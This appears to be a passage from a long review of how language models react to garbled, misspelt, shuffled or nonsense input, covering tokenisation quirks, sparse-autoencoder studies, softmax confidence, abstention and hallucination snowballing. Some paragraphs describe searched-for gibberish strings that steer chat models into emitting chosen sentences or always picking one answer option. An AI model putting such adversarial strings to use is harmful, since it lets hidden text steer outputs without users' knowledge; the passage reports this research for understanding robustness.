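The models understood words split into unusual pieces but took them for misspellings. Llama 3.1 8B could repeat such a word correctly more than 90% of the time. The researchers then showed it a real misspelling and a correctly spelt word split this way, and asked which was misspelt. The chat version chose correctly 56% of the time and the base model 48%, where guessing would give 50%.

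Base models tried to continue these supposed misspellings in the same style, producing text such as "I aam glade tio hear", while chat models answered in normal English. Zheng and colleagues traced this difference to supervised fine-tuning, and in particular to the markers that separate the user's question from the model's reply. They fine-tuned a small Llama model with and without these markers, then gave both resulting models questions cut into single characters. Common English words made up 79% of the words in the replies from the model trained with the markers, but only 7% from the one trained without them.

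Fine-tuning had therefore taught the models to reply in fluent English even when the question looked badly damaged. This helps people who make typing errors, but users cannot tell from a fluent reply how well the model could read the question.

Models cope less well with unusual cuts in other languages than in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages. Random cuts lowered performance by an average of 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces. Extra training on unusual cuts made the models more robust, and training on English examples alone also helped in other languages.

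Larger models could already repair much worse damage in 2023. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters within words, which changes the tokens drastically. Even when they completely scrambled every word, GPT-4 removed 95% of the difference between the damaged sentence and the original. Most of the other models they tested struggled with such text.

### Tokens that a model hardly learned

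Conversely, a string that people can read easily is sometimes strange to the model. The username "davidjl", with a space in front, is a single token in GPT-4's vocabulary. Willison shows that when Riley Goodside asked GPT-4 to repeat the name in 2023, it wrote "jndl". When he asked how many letters the name had, it replied that "jdnl" had four. Both replies contain j, d and l, so the model had learned something about the token, but not enough to spell it. It did not mention any difficulty reading the name.

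The best-known token of this sort is "SolidGoldMagikarp", another username. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported in 2023 that GPT-3 models could not repeat it. The likely cause is a mismatch between the text developers use to build the vocabulary and the text they use to train the model. A username that is common in the vocabulary text gets its own token, but if it is rare in the training text, that token's vector hardly changes from its random starting values. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for undertrained tokens automatically by comparing their vectors with those of tokens that training had never used, and found examples in many models.

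Byte-pair encoding can also leave unused tokens behind. In the small example above, every "lo" is part of "low" and every "es" is part of "est", so after the merges neither "lo" nor "es" appears on its own, and a model trained on that text would learn nothing about them. Yet the gibberish string "dlowtes" contains "es". The forum discussion *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* suggests that real vocabularies contain such leftovers. For example, "GoldMagikarp" and "SolidGoldMagikarp" are both tokens. Leftover merges may not be the whole explanation, though, because one participant noticed a gap in the pattern: "behavi" and "behavior" are tokens, but "behavio" is not.

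A token can also be familiar in one context and unfamiliar in others. *SmartyHeaderCode*, a forum post about odd tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gives the example of "innitus", which probably almost always follows a "t" in training, as part of "tinnitus". The model may therefore react strangely when the token appears without the "t". The post presents this as speculation, and its examples come from only 2,000 of the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

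Newer vocabularies contain longer tokens, especially for languages other than English. *Problematic Tokens* (2024) shows a Chinese text that takes 12 tokens in GPT-4 and 2 in GPT-4o. Longer tokens make a model faster and cheaper to run, but a whole phrase is rarer than its parts, so the model is trained on fewer examples of it.

Undertrained tokens probably matter little when someone types random letters, because the tokeniser mostly splits these into short, common pieces. They could matter more in the strings that Eshra and colleagues generated from a model's whole vocabulary. "ForCanBeConverted", the fragment that Phi-4-reasoning picked out, may be an example, because it looks like part of a longer name from program code.

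### New words and hidden meanings

A readable word can mean almost nothing to a model if its token is undertrained, and training can give meaning to a new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new token to Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained only that token's vector. For one such word, each of the 2,100 training examples paired a request for this new type of answer with a reply of about one sentence. Gemma normally answered these questions in about 43 sentences. After training, using the new word in a request closed 98% of the gap between Gemma's usual reply length and that of the examples.

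In an early, informal version of this experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its new word, and one it suggested was "lack". This seemed wrong, but asking for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms" because they affect models in a way that people would not expect.

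Most of the synonyms were less successful. Across seven new words, the first synonym tested closed an average of only 25% of the gap. For a word that meant "long", Gemma suggested "detailed", which made its answers slightly shorter. A model can list plausible synonyms for a word without correctly describing how the word affects it.

Whole strings can also carry a meaning that people do not see. Cherepanova and Zou chose sentences from Wikipedia and searched for nonsense strings that would make a model respond with them. One string, which began "Azchts !ardedrouazy wal Wikipedia ranked autre", made Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, respond with "Marouane Chamakh is a former professional footballer who played as a forward." The search succeeded for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences they tried with Vicuna-7B, and for 40% with Llama 2 7B.

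The strings contained some recognisable hints. On average, about 2 of the 20 tokens in a string also appeared in the chosen sentence. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although the sentences themselves did not. Removing or replacing one token stopped more than 70% of the successful strings from working. When given completely random tokens, the models usually replied that the question made no sense. Cherepanova and Zou give no count for this, but it suggests that these older models often handled random strings sensibly.

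*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models can also respond to gibberish. The researchers gave models difficult multiple-choice science questions from a test called GPQA. The questions were normal, but the instructions before them were mostly meaningless letters, digits and punctuation, with a few English words about how to format the answer. A search program had tried many such instructions on other questions and kept those that led to the most correct answers. The table compares these instructions with the best of seven standard ones, such as a request to reason step by step.

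| Model | Best standard instruction | Gibberish instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 29.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 55.2% |

Only the largest model clearly did better with gibberish. The standard scores are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test had 90 questions and that OLMo's scores differed by only one question. Even for Qwen3.5-27B, the English words about formatting may explain part of the improvement.

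Gibberish was much worse than readable text at conveying a specific instruction. The researchers searched for text that would make Qwen3.5-27B always choose option A. With readable but irrelevant instructions, the model chose A 99.7% of the time, compared with 57% for the best gibberish they found. A meaningless-looking string can therefore change how a model behaves, but in this experiment it was not a general substitute for language.

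### Invented names made of ordinary pieces

Tokenisation explains why a model can process any string, and why fragments of random text can resemble code or other familiar material. It does not explain why a model would read the imaginary Delta Air train crash as something it knows. Every word in that name is common, and a report of a real crash could contain the same tokens. Most BullshitBench questions likewise combine real terms in ways that make no sense. Giving the model single letters instead of longer tokens would not help, because the letters in an invented name are familiar too.

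Models can also behave differently with the same tokeniser. The base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B receive identical tokens and make the same mistake about oddly split words, but only the chat version then answers in normal English. Cammarata's short introduction for GPT-3 also worked without changing the vocabulary. Whether a model answers or objects therefore depends heavily on what happens after tokenisation.

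## How a model's inner layers find concepts in noise

Researchers examine the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token, to see which concepts a model finds in its input. They usually find more concepts when they scramble the input. Some of the increase may come from the sparse autoencoder, the small network they use to count concepts.

### Concepts as directions

In Pythia-160m, a small language model for research, the residual stream holds a list of 768 numbers for each token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a 768-dimensional space. A concept is a direction in this space, given by a fixed list of 768 numbers scaled to length 1. If the model represents a passage as being about law, for example, the token's list contains some amount of a "law" direction, and a larger amount means the concept is more active.

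Only 768 directions can all be at right angles to each other in this space, and a model probably needs many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit them in by using directions that overlap slightly. If only a few concepts are active at a time, the overlaps cause little confusion.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from recordings of a model's activity. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, give the formula

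x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

where x is the residual stream for one token, dᵢ is the direction of concept i, fᵢ(x) is how active that concept is, and b is the same for every input. To compute each fᵢ(x), the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. It then rebuilds the list from the active concepts. If x̂ is the rebuilt list, training minimises the average of

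‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the total activity of all the concepts, multiplied by a setting λ that the researchers choose.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder had learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the list exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the description with one active concept over the one with two.

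The autoencoder's concepts come unlabeled, so researchers label each one by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what those inputs have in common.

### Images of pure noise

The only test with pure noise used images rather than text. Suresh and colleagues studied a version of CLIP, an image model trained on 1.4 billion pairs of pictures and text. They made 1.3 million images by choosing the colour values of every pixel at random. For each of CLIP's 12 layers, they trained an autoencoder with 49,152 concepts only on the activity these images produced.

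Next, the researchers gave CLIP 50,000 photographs. For each concept in a random sample, they found the 16 photographs that activated it most strongly, and they called the concept interpretable if the labels of those photographs were close in meaning. In the early layers, the concepts mostly matched textures and repeating patterns, such as those of dishrags. Layer 6 had concepts for furry dogs and cheeseburgers, layer 11 had one for sharks, and layer 12 had one for elephants.

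Suresh and colleagues also tested whether the concepts could change CLIP's output. They added a concept's direction to the residual stream while CLIP processed 32 unrelated photographs, and called the concept steerable only if CLIP switched to that concept's label for all 32. They report that a very large share of the concepts were interpretable and that a smaller but "non-negligible" number were steerable, mainly in the early and middle layers.

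So random pixels move CLIP's internal activity along some of the same directions that distinguish sharks from elephants. The researchers measured how well the concepts sorted photographs. Because they did not measure how strongly each noise image activated those concepts, their result does not show that CLIP classified any particular noise image as a shark.

Some overlap is inevitable. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions in 768 dimensions, it is typically about 0.04 above or below zero. Given one random direction and n others in d dimensions, the largest cosine is roughly

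√(2 ln n / d)

With n = 49,152 and d = 768, this gives 0.17, slightly above the expected value, which is nearer 0.15. About 140 of the 49,152 directions would have a cosine above 0.1, so a random list of numbers would slightly resemble many concepts. But a direction with a cosine of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the list's squared length, so chance alone would not explain a strongly active concept.

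Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random internal numbers. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the many comparisons it made. Suresh and colleagues partly guard against this kind of error with their steering test, which shows that certain directions affect CLIP's output. But they did not repeat the noise experiment on an untrained CLIP, which would be a useful comparison.

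The concepts also depended on the autoencoder. Suresh and colleagues trained two sets of autoencoders on noise, starting each set from different random values. The sets shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers. They interpret the dip to mean that CLIP explores many possible concepts in its middle layers. It could also mean that there are more ways to describe the activity there equally well.

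Even a conclusive result for images would not transfer directly to random characters, because a language model receives random text as tokens that appeared in its training data, while random pixels need not contain anything familiar. For example, the string "dlowtes" contains the token "low", so if a concept related to "low" became active, it would have some basis in the input.

### Shuffled words

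For text, Suresh and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-160m's activity while it processed ordinary educational web pages. They then cut real passages into chunks of 1 to 30 words, shuffled the chunks, and counted how many concepts were active on average.

| Layer | Ordinary text | 30-word chunks | 6-word chunks | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 43.7 |
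| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 91.5 | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |

Shuffling single words added 81 active concepts at layer 9, more than doubling the number. The number hardly changed in the first three layers, probably because they deal mostly with individual words and short phrases. The increase was also small at the last layer, possibly because the model falls back on a default prediction when the text is strange.

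Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model imposes structure on disordered input. Another explanation is that disordered input may lack the context that ordinarily rules out some meanings of a word. Next to "river", the word "bank" probably does not refer to money. Without such neighbours, concepts for both meanings might stay active. More concepts would then be active inside the model, but not because it had imposed structure on the input.

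The extra concepts could also come from the autoencoder's poor fit to unusual text. In the example with two numbers, the autoencoder needed one concept to rebuild (3, 4). A strange input might instead produce (4, 3), which is just as long but points in a different direction. The exact reconstruction with the smallest total activation uses 3.75 of (0.6, 0.8) and 1.75 of (1, 0). The number of active concepts doubles only because the autoencoder has not learned a direction that matches (4, 3). The model might use a single concept that the autoencoder lacks.

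Comparing the autoencoder's reconstruction errors on ordinary and shuffled text would help show whether the increase reflects a change in the model, a worse fit, or both. On ordinary text, the layer 9 autoencoder accounted for 81% of the variation in Pythia's activity, but Suresh and colleagues give no such figure for shuffled text.

They also shuffled pieces of photographs, but the results are much weaker evidence. With the smallest pieces, the number of active concepts in CLIP's layer 6 rose by only 4%, from 966 to 1,004, and every other layer changed by less than 1%. These autoencoders were also not very sparse, because in most layers they used more active concepts than there are numbers in CLIP's residual stream.

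### Unfaithful summaries

Extra concepts would matter more if they led to false statements. To look for a connection, Suresh and colleagues asked Gemma 2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, to summarise 1,006 articles. Another model scored each summary from 0 to 1 for how much content it included that the article did not support.

For each article, the researchers recorded the highest activity that each of 16,384 concepts reached on any token. They then used partial least squares, a method that compresses many measurements into a few weighted sums, to predict the summary's score. They tested the predictions on articles they had left out of the fitting. The concepts at layer 11 worked best, accounting for about 27% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.271). These concepts also predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median with 73% accuracy, where guessing would give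 50%. The concepts at layer 18 predicted the scores no better than chance.

The prediction used only the concepts that the article activated before Gemma wrote anything, so it may have identified articles that are hard to summarise. For example, a football story full of names and transfer rumours gives a small model more chances to make mistakes than a simple announcement does. The method also used which concepts were active and how strongly, not how many were active, so it did not test whether more active concepts lead to more hallucination.

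Results on other tasks were mixed. On trivia questions, the best version of the concept method rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one 71% of the time, compared with 69% for the best of five established methods. On questions about a supplied text, the concept method did so only 54% of the time, compared with 66% for the best established method.

Suresh and colleagues then tried to reduce the hallucinations. They chose the ten concepts at layer 11 that mattered most for the prediction and set their activity to zero while Gemma processed the articles. For the 252 articles with the worst original summaries, the mean hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. One original summary wrongly stated that a review of care for older people in Wales would finish by the end of 2023. After the change, Gemma described the review without the invented date.

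This improvement may partly be regression to the mean. The researchers selected the summaries with the worst scores, and some of those scores were probably due to chance in Gemma's wording. Any change to its internal activity could change the wording, and a new summary of the same article would often score better. If the average score for all articles were 0.5 and the scores of two summaries of the same article had a correlation of 0.5 (both numbers are made up), new summaries of the worst quarter would average 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.91 − 0.5), or about 0.7, even if the change did nothing to prevent hallucination.

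The drop of 0.19 is weak evidence that these particular ten concepts caused the hallucinations. Suresh and colleagues do not report setting ten randomly chosen concepts to zero as a control, or what happened to the other 754 summaries.

### Typos

The same group returned to the question with typos, which are more common in real use than shuffled words. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a very small GPT-2 model on simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain almost no typos, so a misspelt word would be new to the model. Each character was a separate token, so a typo could not change how the tokeniser split the rest of the word.

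The researchers swapped neighbouring letters, replaced letters with nearby ones on the keyboard, or changed capital letters. The number of different concepts active in the model as it read a story rose with the share of misspelt words. When every word contained a typo, the number at layer 6 was nearly 30% higher than for the original text.

They also put typos in the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Typos in just 5% of the words reduced the accuracy of all three models they tested:

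| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.26% | 86.45% |

GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, mentioned the typos in the questions in most of its written reasoning, but its error rate still rose from 8.7% to 13.6%.

Some of the lost accuracy may have come from memorisation, since a model might recognise the exact wording of a question it saw in training, and typos would disrupt this. Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two of the models on a version of the test designed to exclude such questions. With typos in 75% of the words, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 13.3 on the original test. Llama's fell by 7.4 points, less than half of what it lost on the original test when only 5% of the words had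 typos. The number of active concepts in Llama still rose, by up to 10.2%.

These experiments show that typos reduce accuracy and increase the number of active concepts, but they don't show that the extra concepts cause the errors. As a possible remedy, Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. The training pushed the concept activity for these passages towards the average for clean text. Llama's accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But its accuracy on the clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap narrowed only from 10.5 points to 9.6. Most of the improvement therefore seems not to have come from reducing the effect of the transcription errors.

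### The energy score

The 2026 paper also combines poor fit and unusual concepts into one measure of how unfamiliar an input is, the energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The first term is the input's reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the training data. In the second term, zᵢ is the activity of concept i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which that concept was active. Rare concepts raise the score. With natural logarithms, a concept that was active in 1% of the training examples has a weight of about 4.6. The weight is 0 for a concept that was active in half of them and negative for a more common one, which therefore lowers the score.

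For the small GPT-2 model, ordinary stories had an average energy score of 527.9, and the same stories with typos in half the words averaged 568.7. Scores were also higher for other writing styles, averaging 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare, which differs more from the simple stories.

Suresh and colleagues compared how well different measures distinguish clean text from text with typos in 20% of the words. On the same scale as the hallucination detector, the energy score reached 82%. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's activity is from its usual range, reached 76%. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens, reached only 57%. With typos in 80% of the words, the energy score reached 99.9%.

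If the autoencoder fits an input badly, that alone suggests the input is unusual, whether or not the extra concepts are real. The 2026 paper is more careful on this point than the 2025 one. It acknowledges that autoencoders with different starting values find different individual concepts, so it relies on overall measures, which stayed nearly the same across three new sets of starting values.

The energy score shows that a model's activity contains information about how unusual the input is. However, researchers calculate this score, and the model does not receive it. Other researchers have found concepts inside models that distinguish known names from unknown ones, and a model could use these concepts when it answers.

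### Autoencoders with random directions

Interpreting individual concepts is riskier than using overall measures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions combined in each data point. In the more realistic of two versions, some directions were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in this data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The directions the autoencoders found were mostly the common ones.

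The autoencoder used at Pythia's layer 9 in the shuffled-word experiment accounted for 81% of the variation on ordinary text, but an autoencoder can rebuild activity fairly well without finding the concepts the model actually uses. It may miss directions that were rare in training, and those could be the ones that strange text activates. The artificial data is only a rough guide, since Korznikov and colleagues chose its structure and did not test the type of autoencoder that Suresh and colleagues used in this experiment.

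In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activity of real language models while keeping part of each one random. In some, the directions stayed at or near their random starting values. In others, the researchers fixed the weights that determine when each concept becomes active. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether changing a concept changes the model's output as intended, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

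A convincing set of examples for a concept is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the model uses. However, one of the designs allowed a good deal of learning while keeping its directions "close to random". Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, but it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start, far above the 0.15 or so expected by chance. A good score for this design therefore does not mean that random directions are as useful as learned ones.

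### Single neurons as the unit

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying the model's own neurons. A neuron is a unit in the second part of each layer. It computes one number for each token, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were not a natural unit for people to understand, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. This was a major reason researchers adopted sparse autoencoders.

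Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder concepts do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that earlier researchers had misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who wrote the "yo be real" introduction for GPT-3, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Counting positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs.

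A neuron's job is sometimes broader than it first appears. One neuron learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters side by side. A researcher who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might think the neuron had two unrelated jobs. Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity researchers include and what they count as one job.

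Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of only at what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B became active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron made the token "John" more likely.

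Neurons could still be difficult to use because a model needs so many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the specialised parts of one Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compares 23 models under the same limit on the loss and finds that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

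The same method could help explain the result with shuffled words. Researchers could measure how many neurons Pythia-160m needs at each layer to keep its predictions almost unchanged, both on ordinary text and on the same text with its words shuffled. A neuron's activity is part of the model's own computation, so an autoencoder's poor fit could not affect the count. If the number of neurons also doubled at layer 9, that would be much stronger evidence that shuffling makes the model itself do more.

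## Why the output step always yields a plausible answer

However a model's layers interpret an input, the last step is the same: the softmax formula turns the tokens' scores into probabilities. If the scores are z₁ to zₙ, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Exp(z) is always positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

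If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The order stays the same, but the leading token's probability is much higher. Many services let users scale the scores through a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles them.

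Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Scores of −98, −99 and −100 also give 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities therefore can't show that every option fits badly. If all the scores are equal, each of gpt-oss-120b's 201,088 tokens gets a probability of about 0.000005. That would be a clear sign of uncertainty, but the software would still pick a token.

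A language model can answer "none of these" only if training has given it an output for that, either a special token or words such as "I don't know". Some chat models have learned to use such words for unfamiliar names. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to name a sport when asked which one Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays.

### High confidence far from the training data

Strange input could produce either one dominant probability or many small ones. Research has found both in image classifiers, which use softmax to divide probability among a fixed list of labels.

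Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used search programs to find images that classifiers would label with high confidence. Some were images that people could not recognise, but the classifiers labelled them as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. For example, a classifier labelled an image that looked like television static as "lion".

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. A ReLU network replaces negative numbers with zero between its layers. This divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every score is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. An input that moves far enough in one direction stays in a single region, where each score changes at a constant rate.

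Suppose one label's lead in score over another grows by 0.1 for each unit of distance. At a distance of 10, the lead is 1 and the leading label has a probability of 0.731. At a distance of 100, the lead is 10 and the probability is 0.99995. The probability rises because the scores have grown, as they did when we doubled them, even though the input contains no better evidence for the label.

Real inputs can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that the values in an image have a fixed range, so confidence can't become arbitrarily high. A language model's input is also limited, because every token's vector comes from a fixed list. Hein and colleagues also proposed a remedy for images. During training, they searched near unfamiliar inputs for the ones that produced the highest confidence,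 and trained the network to be less confident on them. This greatly reduced confidence far from the training data and left accuracy on the original task about the same.

### Drifting towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found instead that as inputs became more unusual, networks' predictions moved closer to the best constant guess, which is the prediction that would do best on the training data if the network could not see the input. They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and measured how unusual the new inputs were by how easily a small model could learn to tell them apart from the training data.

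For a classifier with ten equally common labels, the best constant guess is 10% for each. If its predictions drift toward that guess as inputs become stranger, its confidence should fall. The same drift appeared in networks that predicted a number and a margin of error. Their margins grew as the inputs became stranger, so the networks were not just shrinking all their outputs.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to two effects inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants, called biases. The weights respond strongly to directions that were common in training and weakly to others. For example, a layer that responds only to the first number in a pair produces a signal of 5 from a familiar input of (5, 0), but a signal of 1 from a strange input of (1, 4.9), which is about as long. Over several layers, the signal from a strange input shrinks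 and the biases account for more of the output.

The biases alone give a sensible average answer. The researchers calculated what two kinds of network would predict if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the predictions were close to the best constant guess. They also proved a related result for a simplified type of ReLU network, in which training leaves each layer responding to little more than one direction.

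The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the proof by Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of limited size, whereas Hein and colleagues considered inputs that move further and further away. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to produce a wrong prediction. The images that Nguyen and colleagues found belong in this group, because a program had searched for images that a classifier would label with high confidence. They show that such images exist, not that classifiers usually label static as a lion. The same caution applies to the nonsense strings that Cherepanova and Zou used on chat models, which also came from a search.

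### Making abstention the default

If a network drifts towards a default, its developers can try to make that default a safe one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action on an image. The reward was +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong label and 0 for abstaining. The network then took the action with the highest predicted reward.

With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same one earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4), or −3.5. Abstaining earns 0, so it is the best action for a network that ignores the image. When the network can classify an image, choosing a label is better than abstaining if the label's probability p satisfies p − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8.

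The researchers compared this design with ordinary classifiers on four image datasets. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became stranger, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often and lost fewer points, although their training included no such images. The ordinary classifiers almost never abstained. Abstention was never the correct label in their training data, so their outputs could not reach abstention by drifting towards the average of those labels.

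It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. The only text network in the study classified reviews rather than generating text. If a language model learned only from raw text, its best constant guess would be the overall token frequencies, so its default would favour commas and words like "the". Fine-tuning can give a model a more specific default, a "blind guess" that resembles the answers in its training examples. Most language models also rescale the residual stream before computing the scores, which could offset some of the shrinking. Still, such a default may explain why shuffling words had so little effect on Pythia-160m's last layer.

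### Certain of the form, unsure of the content

Even when a language model is very unsure of a fact, it can be nearly certain what kind of word comes next. Suppose a model continues the sentence "Velmorite is mined in", and velmorite is an invented mineral. No country is a good answer, but the grammar and the topic make a country's name likely to come next. The table compares this sentence with one about a real gemstone, using made-up probabilities and treating each country's name as one token.

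| Next token | "Lapis lazuli is mined in" | "Velmorite is mined in" |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest country | 0.80 (Afghanistan) | 0.12 (Chile) |
| 30 other countries together | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In both cases, the model gives a probability of 0.95 to some country. Entropy can separate this certainty about form from the doubt about content. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In both sentences, the uncertainty about whether a country comes next is only 0.29 bits. If a country does come next, and the 30 others are equally likely, the uncertainty about which one is 1.4 bits for lapis lazuli and 4.8 bits for velmorite, the latter being about the same as for a random choice among 29 countries.

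The user doesn't see these numbers. Greedy decoding would write "Chile" every time, which makes the answer look reliable. Sampling would produce Chile about once in eight attempts and a different country in most of the others, so asking several times would reveal the uncertainty. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would obscure it again by raising the probability of Chile from 0.12 to about 0.39, although the model would have no more information about velmorite.

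Averaging token probabilities over the whole answer can also hide uncertainty about the country. If nine tokens of a ten-token sentence each have a probability of 0.9 and the token naming the country has 0.12, the average is 0.82, which mostly reflects how predictable English is.

As with the imaginary train crash, the answer also depends on how the text begins. "I don't know" is a natural reply to "Where is velmorite mined?" but a very unlikely continuation of "Velmorite is mined in".

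### How one word binds the rest

Once the software has picked "Chile", the word becomes part of the text the model continues. A sentence about the Atacama Desert or Chilean exports is now likely, and it will fit the first guess. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, call such a chain "hallucination snowballing".

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" presents three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false explanation. When shown these false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%, so many of the false claims did not come from missing knowledge. If a model starts its answer about a prime number with "No, it is not prime, because it is divisible by", the next word has to be a number, and any number that would support the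 answer is wrong, even if the model could do the division correctly when asked about it alone.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing through the associations a model has learned between pieces of text. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer makes further wrong answers more likely, much as a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested how the tendency of unsupported claims to follow one another changes with model size. Models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families wrote long factual answers, and Chakrabarti recorded which claims had support. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely.

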